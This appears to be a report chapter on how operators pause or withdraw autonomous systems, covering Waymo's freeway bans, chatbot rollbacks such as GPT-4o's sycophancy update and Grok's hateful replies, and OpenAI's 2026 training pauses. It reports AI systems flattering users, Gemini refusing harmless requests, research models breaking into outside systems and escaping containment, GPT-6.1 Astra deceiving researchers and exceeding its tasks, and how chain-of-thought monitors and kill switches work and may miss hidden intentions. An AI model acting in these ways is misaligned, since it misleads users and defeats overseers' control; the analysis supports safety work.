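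Waymo said that day that it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) to evaluate its performance (Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It did not say when the wider pause began. City service continued everywhere, with more than half a million trips a week.

Waymo had reacted faster in the spring. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered a construction zone, but in November its cars were still entering closed lanes four days after the incident near Burlingame. Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Engineers who have just repaired a fault may tend to treat new cases as left over from the old fault rather than as evidence that the repair failed.

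The 11 autumn incidents occurred within 40 days, and the 13 spring incidents within 38 days. Despite these similar totals, the repair may have helped. If Waymo drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, the number of incidents per mile may have fallen. Outsiders cannot tell unless Waymo publishes its freeway mileage.

By 30 November Waymo had issued two further recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had already installed new software to fix this. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and had no software fix yet, so Waymo kept the cars off freeways in the interim. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gives the total as 3,871 cars, but that figure is from June and probably out of date.

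The freeway pause was still in force at the end of November. Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before the DMV lifts its ban. The DMV has set no timetable for doing so. Passengers meanwhile pay more for longer routes on local roads, Inquisitr reports. Some trips on the peninsula south of San Francisco took 45 minutes or even more than an hour before freeway access shortened them.

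### Whether a good safety record is a reason not to pause

Waymo has a strong general argument for keeping its cars on the road. Its own analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune reported in November that the company's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes over those miles than comparable human drivers. If that is right, comparable human drivers are involved in more than five times as many injury crashes per mile, and replacing Waymo's cars with them would lead to more injuries.

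But an average over so many miles is weak evidence of safety in a rare setting. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. Over 270 million miles, they would have 270, and Waymo's cars about 49. Now suppose one mile in every 1,000 was in a setting where Waymo's cars had ten times the human rate of injury crashes. Those 270,000 miles would account for only 2.7 of the 49 crashes. Without those miles, Waymo's cars would have 83% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82%, so an operator looking only at the overall figure would not notice the problem.

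The actual figure is even weaker evidence about freeways, because Waymo's public freeway service was only months old when the analysis ended and most of the miles were probably on city streets. The analysis also counts only crashes, so it leaves out the incidents in construction zones, where a car can speed past road workers without hitting them. It was reasonable for the DMV to act on the danger without waiting for an injury, because the first one could be a worker's death.

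The average is still useful for deciding how much of the service to stop. If trips average five miles, half a million trips a week come to 2.5 million miles. At the invented rate of one injury crash per million miles, human drivers would have 2.5 injury crashes a week on those trips and Waymo's cars about 0.45. Stopping the whole service could therefore cause about two more injury crashes a week if every passenger switched to a human driver. Stopping only the freeway trips removes the known danger and keeps most of the benefit. Waymo's safety record is a good argument against a full stop in November, but it does little to support keeping the freeway trips running.

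Even a partial pause has drawbacks. Longer routes expose passengers to more city traffic, and some passengers will take a human-driven car on the freeway instead. Judging whether the pause makes passengers safer would require Waymo's crash rate on freeways, the rate for human drivers on the same roads, and data on how passengers choose to travel during the pause.

### Who ordered each stop, and how much stopped

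| Stop | Who decided | Time from incident to stop | What stopped | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | The DMV in California, Cruise elsewhere | 22 days | All driverless cars | Never in California |
| Power cut, December 2025 | Waymo, perhaps at the city's request | Not published | Service in the affected area | Within days |
| Freeways, May 2026 | Waymo | 1 day | Freeway driving | After 37 days |
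| Freeways, November 2026 | The DMV in California, Waymo elsewhere | 6 days in California, counted from 5 November | Freeway driving | Still paused on 30 November |

Among the stops with known dates, Waymo's own in May was the fastest. A company has its cars' recordings immediately, while a regulator has to obtain them or learn of an incident from the police or a video. But a company also loses money and customers by stopping, and Waymo moved more slowly in November than in May, though it had the same information. Unlike market-wide circuit breakers, the DMV's orders have no published numerical threshold, so nobody could have predicted how many closed-lane incidents would lead to a ban.

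A regulator may be more useful in deciding when a service can restart than in stopping it. In June Waymo judged its own repair, returned to the freeways after 37 days, and had the same kind of incident again by the autumn. Now the DMV has to be satisfied before Waymo can restart. That should catch weak repairs more often, but it may also delay good ones, and the DMV relies on evidence from Waymo.

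State orders also apply only within the state, although the same software runs elsewhere. Both companies chose to extend California's stop to their other cities. Waymo's wider pause still allowed freeway testing outside California with trained staff at the wheel, so the company could keep collecting data on construction zones.

A partial stop works best when staff can identify the dangerous setting without relying on the faulty software. Freeways are on every map, so Waymo can keep its cars off them even if the cars cannot recognise a closed lane. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might also slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) describes Waymo's interim remedy, which was to limit where the cars could drive in bad weather. Staff can use forecasts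 and rainfall reports to decide where such limits should apply.

In 2023, Cruise could not have avoided the danger by limiting its service to certain streets or weather, because a pedestrian can end up under a car on any street and in any weather. Until Cruise repaired the software, it could remove the danger only by putting a person back in the driver's seat or taking the cars off the road.

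## Chatbots and AI features withdrawn after release, 2024 to 2026

A company can stop a chatbot more easily than a robotaxi, which can block a road when it is switched off. Between 2024 and 2026, Google, Apple, OpenAI, xAI and Meta all withdrew chatbots, new versions of models or AI features, sometimes within a day or two of release. Most of these withdrawals followed a faulty update or a flawed launch, so they are better evidence of how fast an operator can act once it knows about a problem than of how it would respond to a sudden change in the world. Such changes do affect chatbots, most obviously when important news breaks after their training data ends.

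### OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Its replies could also reinforce a user's anger or encourage impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company did each day.

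| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and users' feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving acceptably |
| Late on Sunday night | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback, which took about 24 hours |

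The system prompt is a set of instructions that an operator adds to every conversation before the user's first message. OpenAI could override the model's behavior within hours by changing this prompt, and it says the change removed much of the harm. But instructions cannot undo what a model has learned in training, so OpenAI still needed the rollback.

OpenAI applied the override between three and four days after the release began, and finished the rollback after about five days. It spent more than half of that time finding out that something was wrong. OpenAI says it spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. That was sensible, because a hurried partial rollback at Knight Capital had spread a fault to every server.

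The earlier version may also have been sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's leaders received an influx of puzzling e-mails in March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. If sycophancy caused those conversations too, the first sign of the problem came about a month before the April update, and the rollback removed only the latest increase.

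### How users' ratings outweighed the main reward

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is a weighted combination of several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and helpful.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

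A simplified example shows how this could happen. Let M be an answer's score on the main signal, U its score from users' ratings, and w the weight on those ratings. The total reward is

R = (1 − w) · M + w · U

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 from users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose also that OpenAI is considering two changes to training, each of which raises w by 0.15.

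| Changes made | Weight on ratings, w | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Either one | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The honest answer still scores higher when only one of the changes is made, but training begins to favour flattery when both are. Engineers who tested each change separately would therefore have found nothing wrong. OpenAI similarly said in its early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the problem.

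The real update also included newer data and changes to ChatGPT's memory, which lets the chatbot use earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

### Why good test results overruled the testers

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran it through fixed sets of test questions, checked it for safety and had experienced staff talk to it. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The new version did well on the test questions, and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

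The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

Ratings also arrive too early to show some kinds of harm. A ChatGPT user may rate an answer within seconds, but the consequences of bad encouragement can take weeks to appear. This label delay was easy to overlook because the ratings were instant. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

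Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which they were not explicitly testing for. None of the tests the company used to approve a release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good test results, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

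In the blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, software developer Willison (2025) discusses OpenAI's account. He considers the company's biggest mistake to be releasing the update after testers said it seemed "slightly off". He is right that the testers noticed something the measurements had not shown. But "slightly off" is a vague objection, and a company that cancelled every update for such a reason would release very few. OpenAI could have delayed the update and designed a test to find out what was bothering the testers.

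OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, such as its personality or a tendency to make things up, even if the evidence is only qualitative. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a new version first. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

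### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

In early February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini gained the ability to generate images of people. When the feature failed, Google could not roll it back because no earlier version existed.

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explains on Google's behalf that engineers had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Pictures of a single ethnic group would be a poor answer to a request for football players, for example. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as some historical scenes. The model also became much too cautious over time and refused harmless requests.

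After public complaints, Google admitted on Wednesday 21 February that Gemini was "missing the mark", according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024). The next day, almost three weeks after the launch, it paused Gemini's generation of images of people. Google left the rest of Gemini running.

Google said it would release a new version soon. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch procedures and testing in a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024). Google restored the ability to generate images of people about six months later, in August. Google's *New in Gemini* describes an early version for paying users, which used a newer image model and was available first in English.

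### Apple's news summaries, January 2025

Apple took longer to respond to complaints. Its iPhones used AI to condense several notifications into one, and in December 2024 some readers saw a false summary of BBC news in which Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Willison (2024) noted this on 14 December, along with a summary that turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

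The BBC complained that month, but Apple did not reply until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025). Apple first offered to label the summaries more clearly as AI-generated. Publishers and press groups thought this was not enough, because the false headlines appeared next to news organisations' logos. On 16 January, at least 33 days after the first errors became public, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. Readers then saw the original notifications instead.

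The suspension came in a software update for the phones. As Willison understands it, the summaries came from a small model running on the phone. Phones that have not installed an update may keep using the old software, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone at once.

The campaign group Reporters Without Borders wanted the summaries to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No summarising model or human editor could meet that condition. Apple applied a weaker condition. AppleInsider reports that Apple brought the summaries back in a test version of its software in July 2025. Users could choose whether to include news apps, and 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes a warning in red that summaries may change a headline's meaning.

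### Grok follows old instructions for 16 hours, July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users in public on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the surrounding software accidentally brought back outdated instructions, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler.

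The instructions told Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, to reply like a human and not to worry about offending people. When a discussion already contained hate speech, Grok's replies tended to add to it. Knight Capital's losses also began when an update reactivated old code that engineers had left in the system.

xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. Engineers experimented with the instructions to find which lines were responsible. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot on X, which puts the halt at about 3 p.m. Pacific time. News From The States gives a matching time, shortly after 5 p.m. in the central United States. Grok therefore kept running for at least three hours after xAI had noticed the problem. The company could have switched it off first and looked for the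 cause afterwards, since a pause in joke replies and arguments on X would have harmed nobody.

Users probably helped shorten the delay. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a post in which xAI thanked the millions of people on X for helping it identify problems quickly. xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt parts of the system, and added monitoring and checks before release. Grok was posting again within days.

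### Features withdrawn within days in summer 2026

On 7 July 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched an image generator called Muse Image. Anyone who knew the username of a public Instagram account could use its photos to make AI images of the owner, who received no notification. Owners had to opt out if they objected. Meta removed this feature on 10 July, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026), but kept the image generator. (Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, says it lasted a week, but the exact dates make it three days.)

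Privacy worries had spread quickly on social media, and the American actors' union told its members to change their settings. Meta said its new AI feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available (Veiga, 2026, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*). This was a withdrawal rather than a pause, because Meta announced no plan to bring the feature back.

Three weeks later, Google stopped a new feature in Google Earth, its collection of satellite and aerial images, after one day. From 30 July, users could zoom in on a real place and have AI create a picture based on it. Google suggested using this to visualise history or plan buildings. The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) reports that researchers who use satellite images to check claims about wars objected that the feature would make convincing fakes easy to produce.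 In tests on 31 July, journalists at the news agency AFP used it to create pictures of an explosion in Paris and a nuclear site in Iran.

Google first defended the feature by pointing out that the images carried an invisible digital watermark. The watermark helps only people who check for it, and most people who see a picture on social media will not. Later the same day, Google removed the feature because users had shared images that appeared to break its rules. Google called this "rolling back", but it was a pause, because Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* that the company planned to restore the feature with stronger safeguards.

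Both features worked as designed. Outsiders explained the dangers within hours, so the companies could probably have learned of them before launch by asking a few actors or satellite-image researchers.

### Public failures and private ones

| What stopped | Who raised the alarm | Time to stop | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Users and critics | Almost 3 weeks from launch | After about 6 months |
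| Apple's news summaries, 2025 | News organisations | At least 33 days from the first known error | After about 6 months, in a test version |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI's monitoring, including users' feedback | 3 to 4 days to the override, about 5 to the end of the rollback | Not needed, as the earlier version took over |
| Grok's replies on X, 2025 | xAI and users of X | 16 hours | Within days |
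| Muse Image's use of Instagram photos, 2026 | Instagram users and an actors' union | 3 days | None announced |
| Google Earth's image tool, 2026 | Satellite-image researchers | 1 day | Planned, without a date |

The three fastest complete stops involved output that could harm people other than the user. Grok's posts were visible to everyone on X, and people with photos on Instagram had an obvious reason to object when strangers could use their faces. A flattering conversation with GPT-4o was private, and the user might have enjoyed it and so, like the sellers Zillow overpaid, had little reason to complain.

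The features withdrawn quickly in 2026 were only one or three days old, and removing them caused little disruption because few people had come to rely on them. Their quick removal therefore does not show that companies had become more careful. Apple's delay is harder to excuse, because its summaries were optional and readers could see the original headlines instead.

Companies took much longer to restore features than to pause them. Google paused AI-generated images of people a day after admitting the fault, but took six months to restore them. Apple took about as long to restore its feature. An operator can pause a feature by disabling it, but before restarting it, the operator has to change how the model behaves and test the change.

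### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users can also object to the removal of a model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users complained that their workflows had broken, while others felt the loss personally. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

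OpenAI soon agreed to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, though reports differ on when. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) says the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. Platformer dates the promise to Sunday 10 August, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates the announcement to Tuesday 12 August. The reports may describe different steps between the first promise and the model's return.

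Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways (Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). He also called the sudden removal a mistake.

Four months earlier, OpenAI had rolled back a GPT-4o update within days and faced no comparable protest. Users had not had time to grow attached to that update, but by August GPT-4o itself had been in ChatGPT for about 15 months. O'Brien and colleagues had warned in 2023 that companies would hesitate to withdraw models on which many other services depended. GPT-4o's return shows that users' emotional attachment can also make companies reluctant to withdraw a model.

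Restoring a withdrawn model because users protest is a problem for safety. Protests show that people miss the model, but they are poor evidence that it is good for them, since people may value a model for the trait that makes it harmful. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, so when it brought GPT-4o back, it was probably restoring a more sycophantic model.

The operator also has a commercial reason to give in. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that its newer, safer version was not connecting with users, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. He declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

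Abruptly removing a model can harm people who rely on it for support. Platformer argues that companies should give users at least several months to move to another model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. This is a reasonable rule for retiring old models, and it needs the exception because an operator cannot give months of notice before an emergency stop. Notice does not prevent grief, however. Anthropic gave two months' warning before it shut off access to three Claude 3 models in July 2025, and about 200 people then attended a mock funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco.

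OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The company said it had made newer models warmer and easier to customise in response to the complaints. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4o's users protested again, sending thousands of messages during a live podcast with Altman.

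Even then, OpenAI removed the model only from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that developers could still use it in their own products through the company's programming interface. This suits a retirement, but an operator that withdraws a model because it is dangerous would have to end all access to it.

### Breaking news after the training data ends

A chatbot's model learns from text collected up to a certain date, the knowledge cutoff. An important event after that date causes a concept shift, because the same question now has a different correct answer.

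In January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, a little before 9 a.m. in New York, the magazine WIRED asked the free versions of several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the story and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

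WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Anthropic's Claude first answered that no such event had happened as of its cutoff in January 2025. Claude then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Google's chatbot also got the story right.

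A denial can follow from reasoning that is usually sensible. Most claims that a foreign army has just seized a president are false, and a good chatbot should not accept everything a user tells it. The standard rule for updating a belief is

odds after the evidence = odds before × L

where L is how many times likelier the evidence is if the event happened than if it did not. Suppose that, judging by older text, the odds of such a capture are 1 to 10,000, and that people are 100 times as likely to ask about it if it has happened. The odds rise to only 1 to 100, so the story still looks false. Now suppose a search finds reports in many newspapers, and that such reports are 10,000 times as likely if the story is true. The odds become 100 to 1 in its favour.

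The numbers are invented, and chatbots don't explicitly calculate odds like this. The example justifies doubt, but not the flat denials that ChatGPT and Perplexity gave. A chatbot without search whose training data ends a year ago has no evidence about the past year, so it should say that it cannot tell.

In live search, the software decides whether a question needs a search, turns it into a query and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input. The model then answers from both that text and its training. This process can fail at the first step, because a system that treats Maduro's presidency as settled may not search at all. It can also fail if the search returns only older pages. Perplexity's answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which suggests that it relied on information from before the raid.

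An answer on Microsoft's support forum gives further possible reasons why its Copilot chatbot may reject true news. Safety filters may treat a surprising claim about a sensitive subject as misinformation, and the system may not accept a screenshot or an incomplete web address as a source. A forum answer is weak evidence of how Copilot works, but the explanation is plausible. A filter built to stop false rumours could easily stop true reports too in the first hours, when few trusted sources have confirmed them.

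WIRED's test covered one event on one morning, so it cannot show how often chatbots make this mistake. It also used free versions from January 2026, and later models may do better. WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for tools with a knowledge cutoff. Two years earlier, Google's Raghavan had similarly warned that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and recommended Google Search for them. Such warnings do little to help users who don't yet know that something has happened.

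None of the companies discussed above stopped a product because its training data was out of date. Apple's false summaries were about recent news, but its model received the correct headlines and summarised them wrongly, so newer training data would not have been the obvious remedy.

Pausing a chatbot would also be an excessive response to one outdated fact, because most of its other answers would be unaffected. An operator could instead make the chatbot run a search for every question about the affected country, or add a sentence about the event to the system prompt. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's instructions shows that such an override can take only hours. Someone would first have to notice the problem, and a sudden rise in questions about one country could be an early sign. Rolling back to an older model would make the problem worse, since older models usually have earlier training cutoffs.

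### Why nobody can recall released weights

All these companies could stop or change their products because they still controlled the software. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model. After the GPT-4o rollback, a commentator named Roetzer told the Marketing AI Institute that "you can't roll these things back" if a model is open source.

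The developer cannot replace or delete other people's copies. It can publish a corrected version and stop offering the faulty one, but each person or company that runs a copy is in effect its operator and decides whether to switch. Operators can pause or roll back their own copies, but no one can do so for every copy, and some operators may never hear about the fault.

A company can keep control of a model that runs on users' devices. Apple could suspend its summaries on people's phones because it controlled the phones' software updates. The developer of a downloadable model cannot do this, because it does not control updates on the computers where people run the model.

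For some users this is an advantage. People attached to an open model can keep using it, which GPT-4o's users could not do, and a business can rely on a version that will not change overnight. But if the model turns out to have a dangerous fault, the people who most want the dangerous behaviour are the least likely to install the correction. The developer therefore has to find such faults before publishing the weights. OpenAI found GPT-4o's sycophancy only after release, but it could still restore the old version.

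## Frontier labs' pauses in 2026 and the rules for stopping a model

A company can stop a model most easily before releasing it, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and customers soon depend on one they use online. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did this several times by pausing training, limiting what their own staff could do with new models and holding back releases. The public kept using the models already on sale.

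### Training, internal use and public service

A frontier model can do damage during its training, unlike a credit model, which takes no actions while a bank fits it to old loans. In pretraining, the frontier model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it practises tasks, many of which involve running code and using tools. A fault can therefore cause harm months before any customer sees the model.

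OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes them in detail. During research, staff train and test the model in an environment cut off from the internet. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. During external deployment, customers use it. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

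During training, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment, a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm. Once employees have access to the model, the model is mostly no longer isolated, and alignment matters more.

A company can pause one stage and leave the others running. OpenAI, for example, once paused the internal deployment of a new model that could work on its own for long periods. Customers do not notice such a pause, so it is much easier to order than a product withdrawal.

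### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The first sign was the failure of an internal service on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day, 日本時事新聞 reports.

OpenAI responded by pausing every research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says only that the pause came immediately after the incident, so it is uncertain exactly how long OpenAI took to stop the runs. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledges a gap in its earlier monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run with tools.

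The second trigger was a test result. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). With suitable tools and little human direction, a model at this level can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them.

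OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, requires adequate safeguards before release once a model reaches the "High" level. At the higher "Critical" level, it requires them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. This finding therefore led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company acted before it was sure that the model had crossed the Critical threshold, which was sensible because finding out for certain meant running the model more.

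By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. It had yet to move many Astra and cyber-related workloads to more secure systems. OpenAI said these measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it published no figures.

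Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI later concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, as its *Path to Astra* explains, and strengthened the model's protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, within five weeks of the first warning.

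### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that should have prevented it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The software that should then have stopped the run failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

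OpenAI then extended the pause beyond the one run. Until 1 October, it did not train or evaluate its most capable models, or run them with tools. It investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking, so that a single mistake could no longer let a model out. The 11-day pause did not cover the products that customers were using.

The pause's wide scope made sense because the fault was in the training environment. Other models trained there might have found the same gap, so stopping only the model that found it would not have removed the danger.

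### A release withheld

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected to launch it in October. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its tasks.

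Customers missed an upgrade but didn't lose service, because GPT-6 Astra and two smaller new models were already available. The earlier version was the fallback from the start, whereas in 2025 OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update after the faulty version had reached users.

| OpenAI's stops in 2026 | What stopped | What kept running | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Other research, products | One workload at a time |
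| From 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it, products | As each workload met the standard |
| Summer, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other work that met the security rules, products | After two weeks |
| Summer | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs, products | Still on hold on 18 August |
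| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Products | After fixes and tests |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Models already released | No release |

OpenAI did stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September, but this was because Astra's popularity had left it short of computing capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Existing subscribers kept their access.

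### The two 30-minute limits

OpenAI's August post sets out a procedure for stopping a research run.

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or part of a word. They pass suspicious cases to slower and more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning.
2. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something of concern.
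3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at the highest priority.
4. If these teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The fourth step puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Knight Capital's engineers had no such rule in 2012 and searched for the fault while their router kept trading.

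A simple comparison of costs shows when this is a good rule. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, C the cost of pausing a run, and L the harm that a pause would prevent if the alert is real. Pausing is worthwhile when

p · L > C, or p > C/L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real breach would do 50 times as much harm as a pause. Pausing is then right whenever the chance of a real breach exceeds 2%. Even if nine alerts in ten are false, the chance is 10%, so it would be a mistake for staff to continue because the alert was probably false. The same calculation can favour continuing when the stakes are low, so it supports the rule for security breaches but not for every odd result.

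The first limit is weaker than it looks, because the time is counted from when the monitoring system finds something. If the system misses the behaviour, neither limit applies. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Fortune (2026) notes that research has found this reasoning is not always an accurate account of a model's motives or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

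In August the procedure covered all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the added cost on to customers.

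### Stopping output within 35 seconds

The failed stop of 20 September showed that deciding to stop a model has no effect without a working switch. In November OpenAI described a central switch called Control Room. *Control Room* gives the switch's limit as 35 seconds from the decision to stop a job until the model's output ends.

A model working on a long task repeatedly requests its next piece of output from a server. When staff or the monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the task as ended, and the server rejects the model's next request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because servers briefly store earlier permissions. OpenAI says it is working to remove this delay.

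The servers enforce the stop, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function into a program. If Control Room fails, the servers "fail closed", meaning they refuse all requests from frontier research jobs.

Failing closed suits research, where an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time. It would suit a public service less well, because a fault in the switch would cut off every customer. OpenAI says it has separate arrangements for taking down models in its public services and handling emergencies there, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 35-second limit therefore applies to research, not to ChatGPT.

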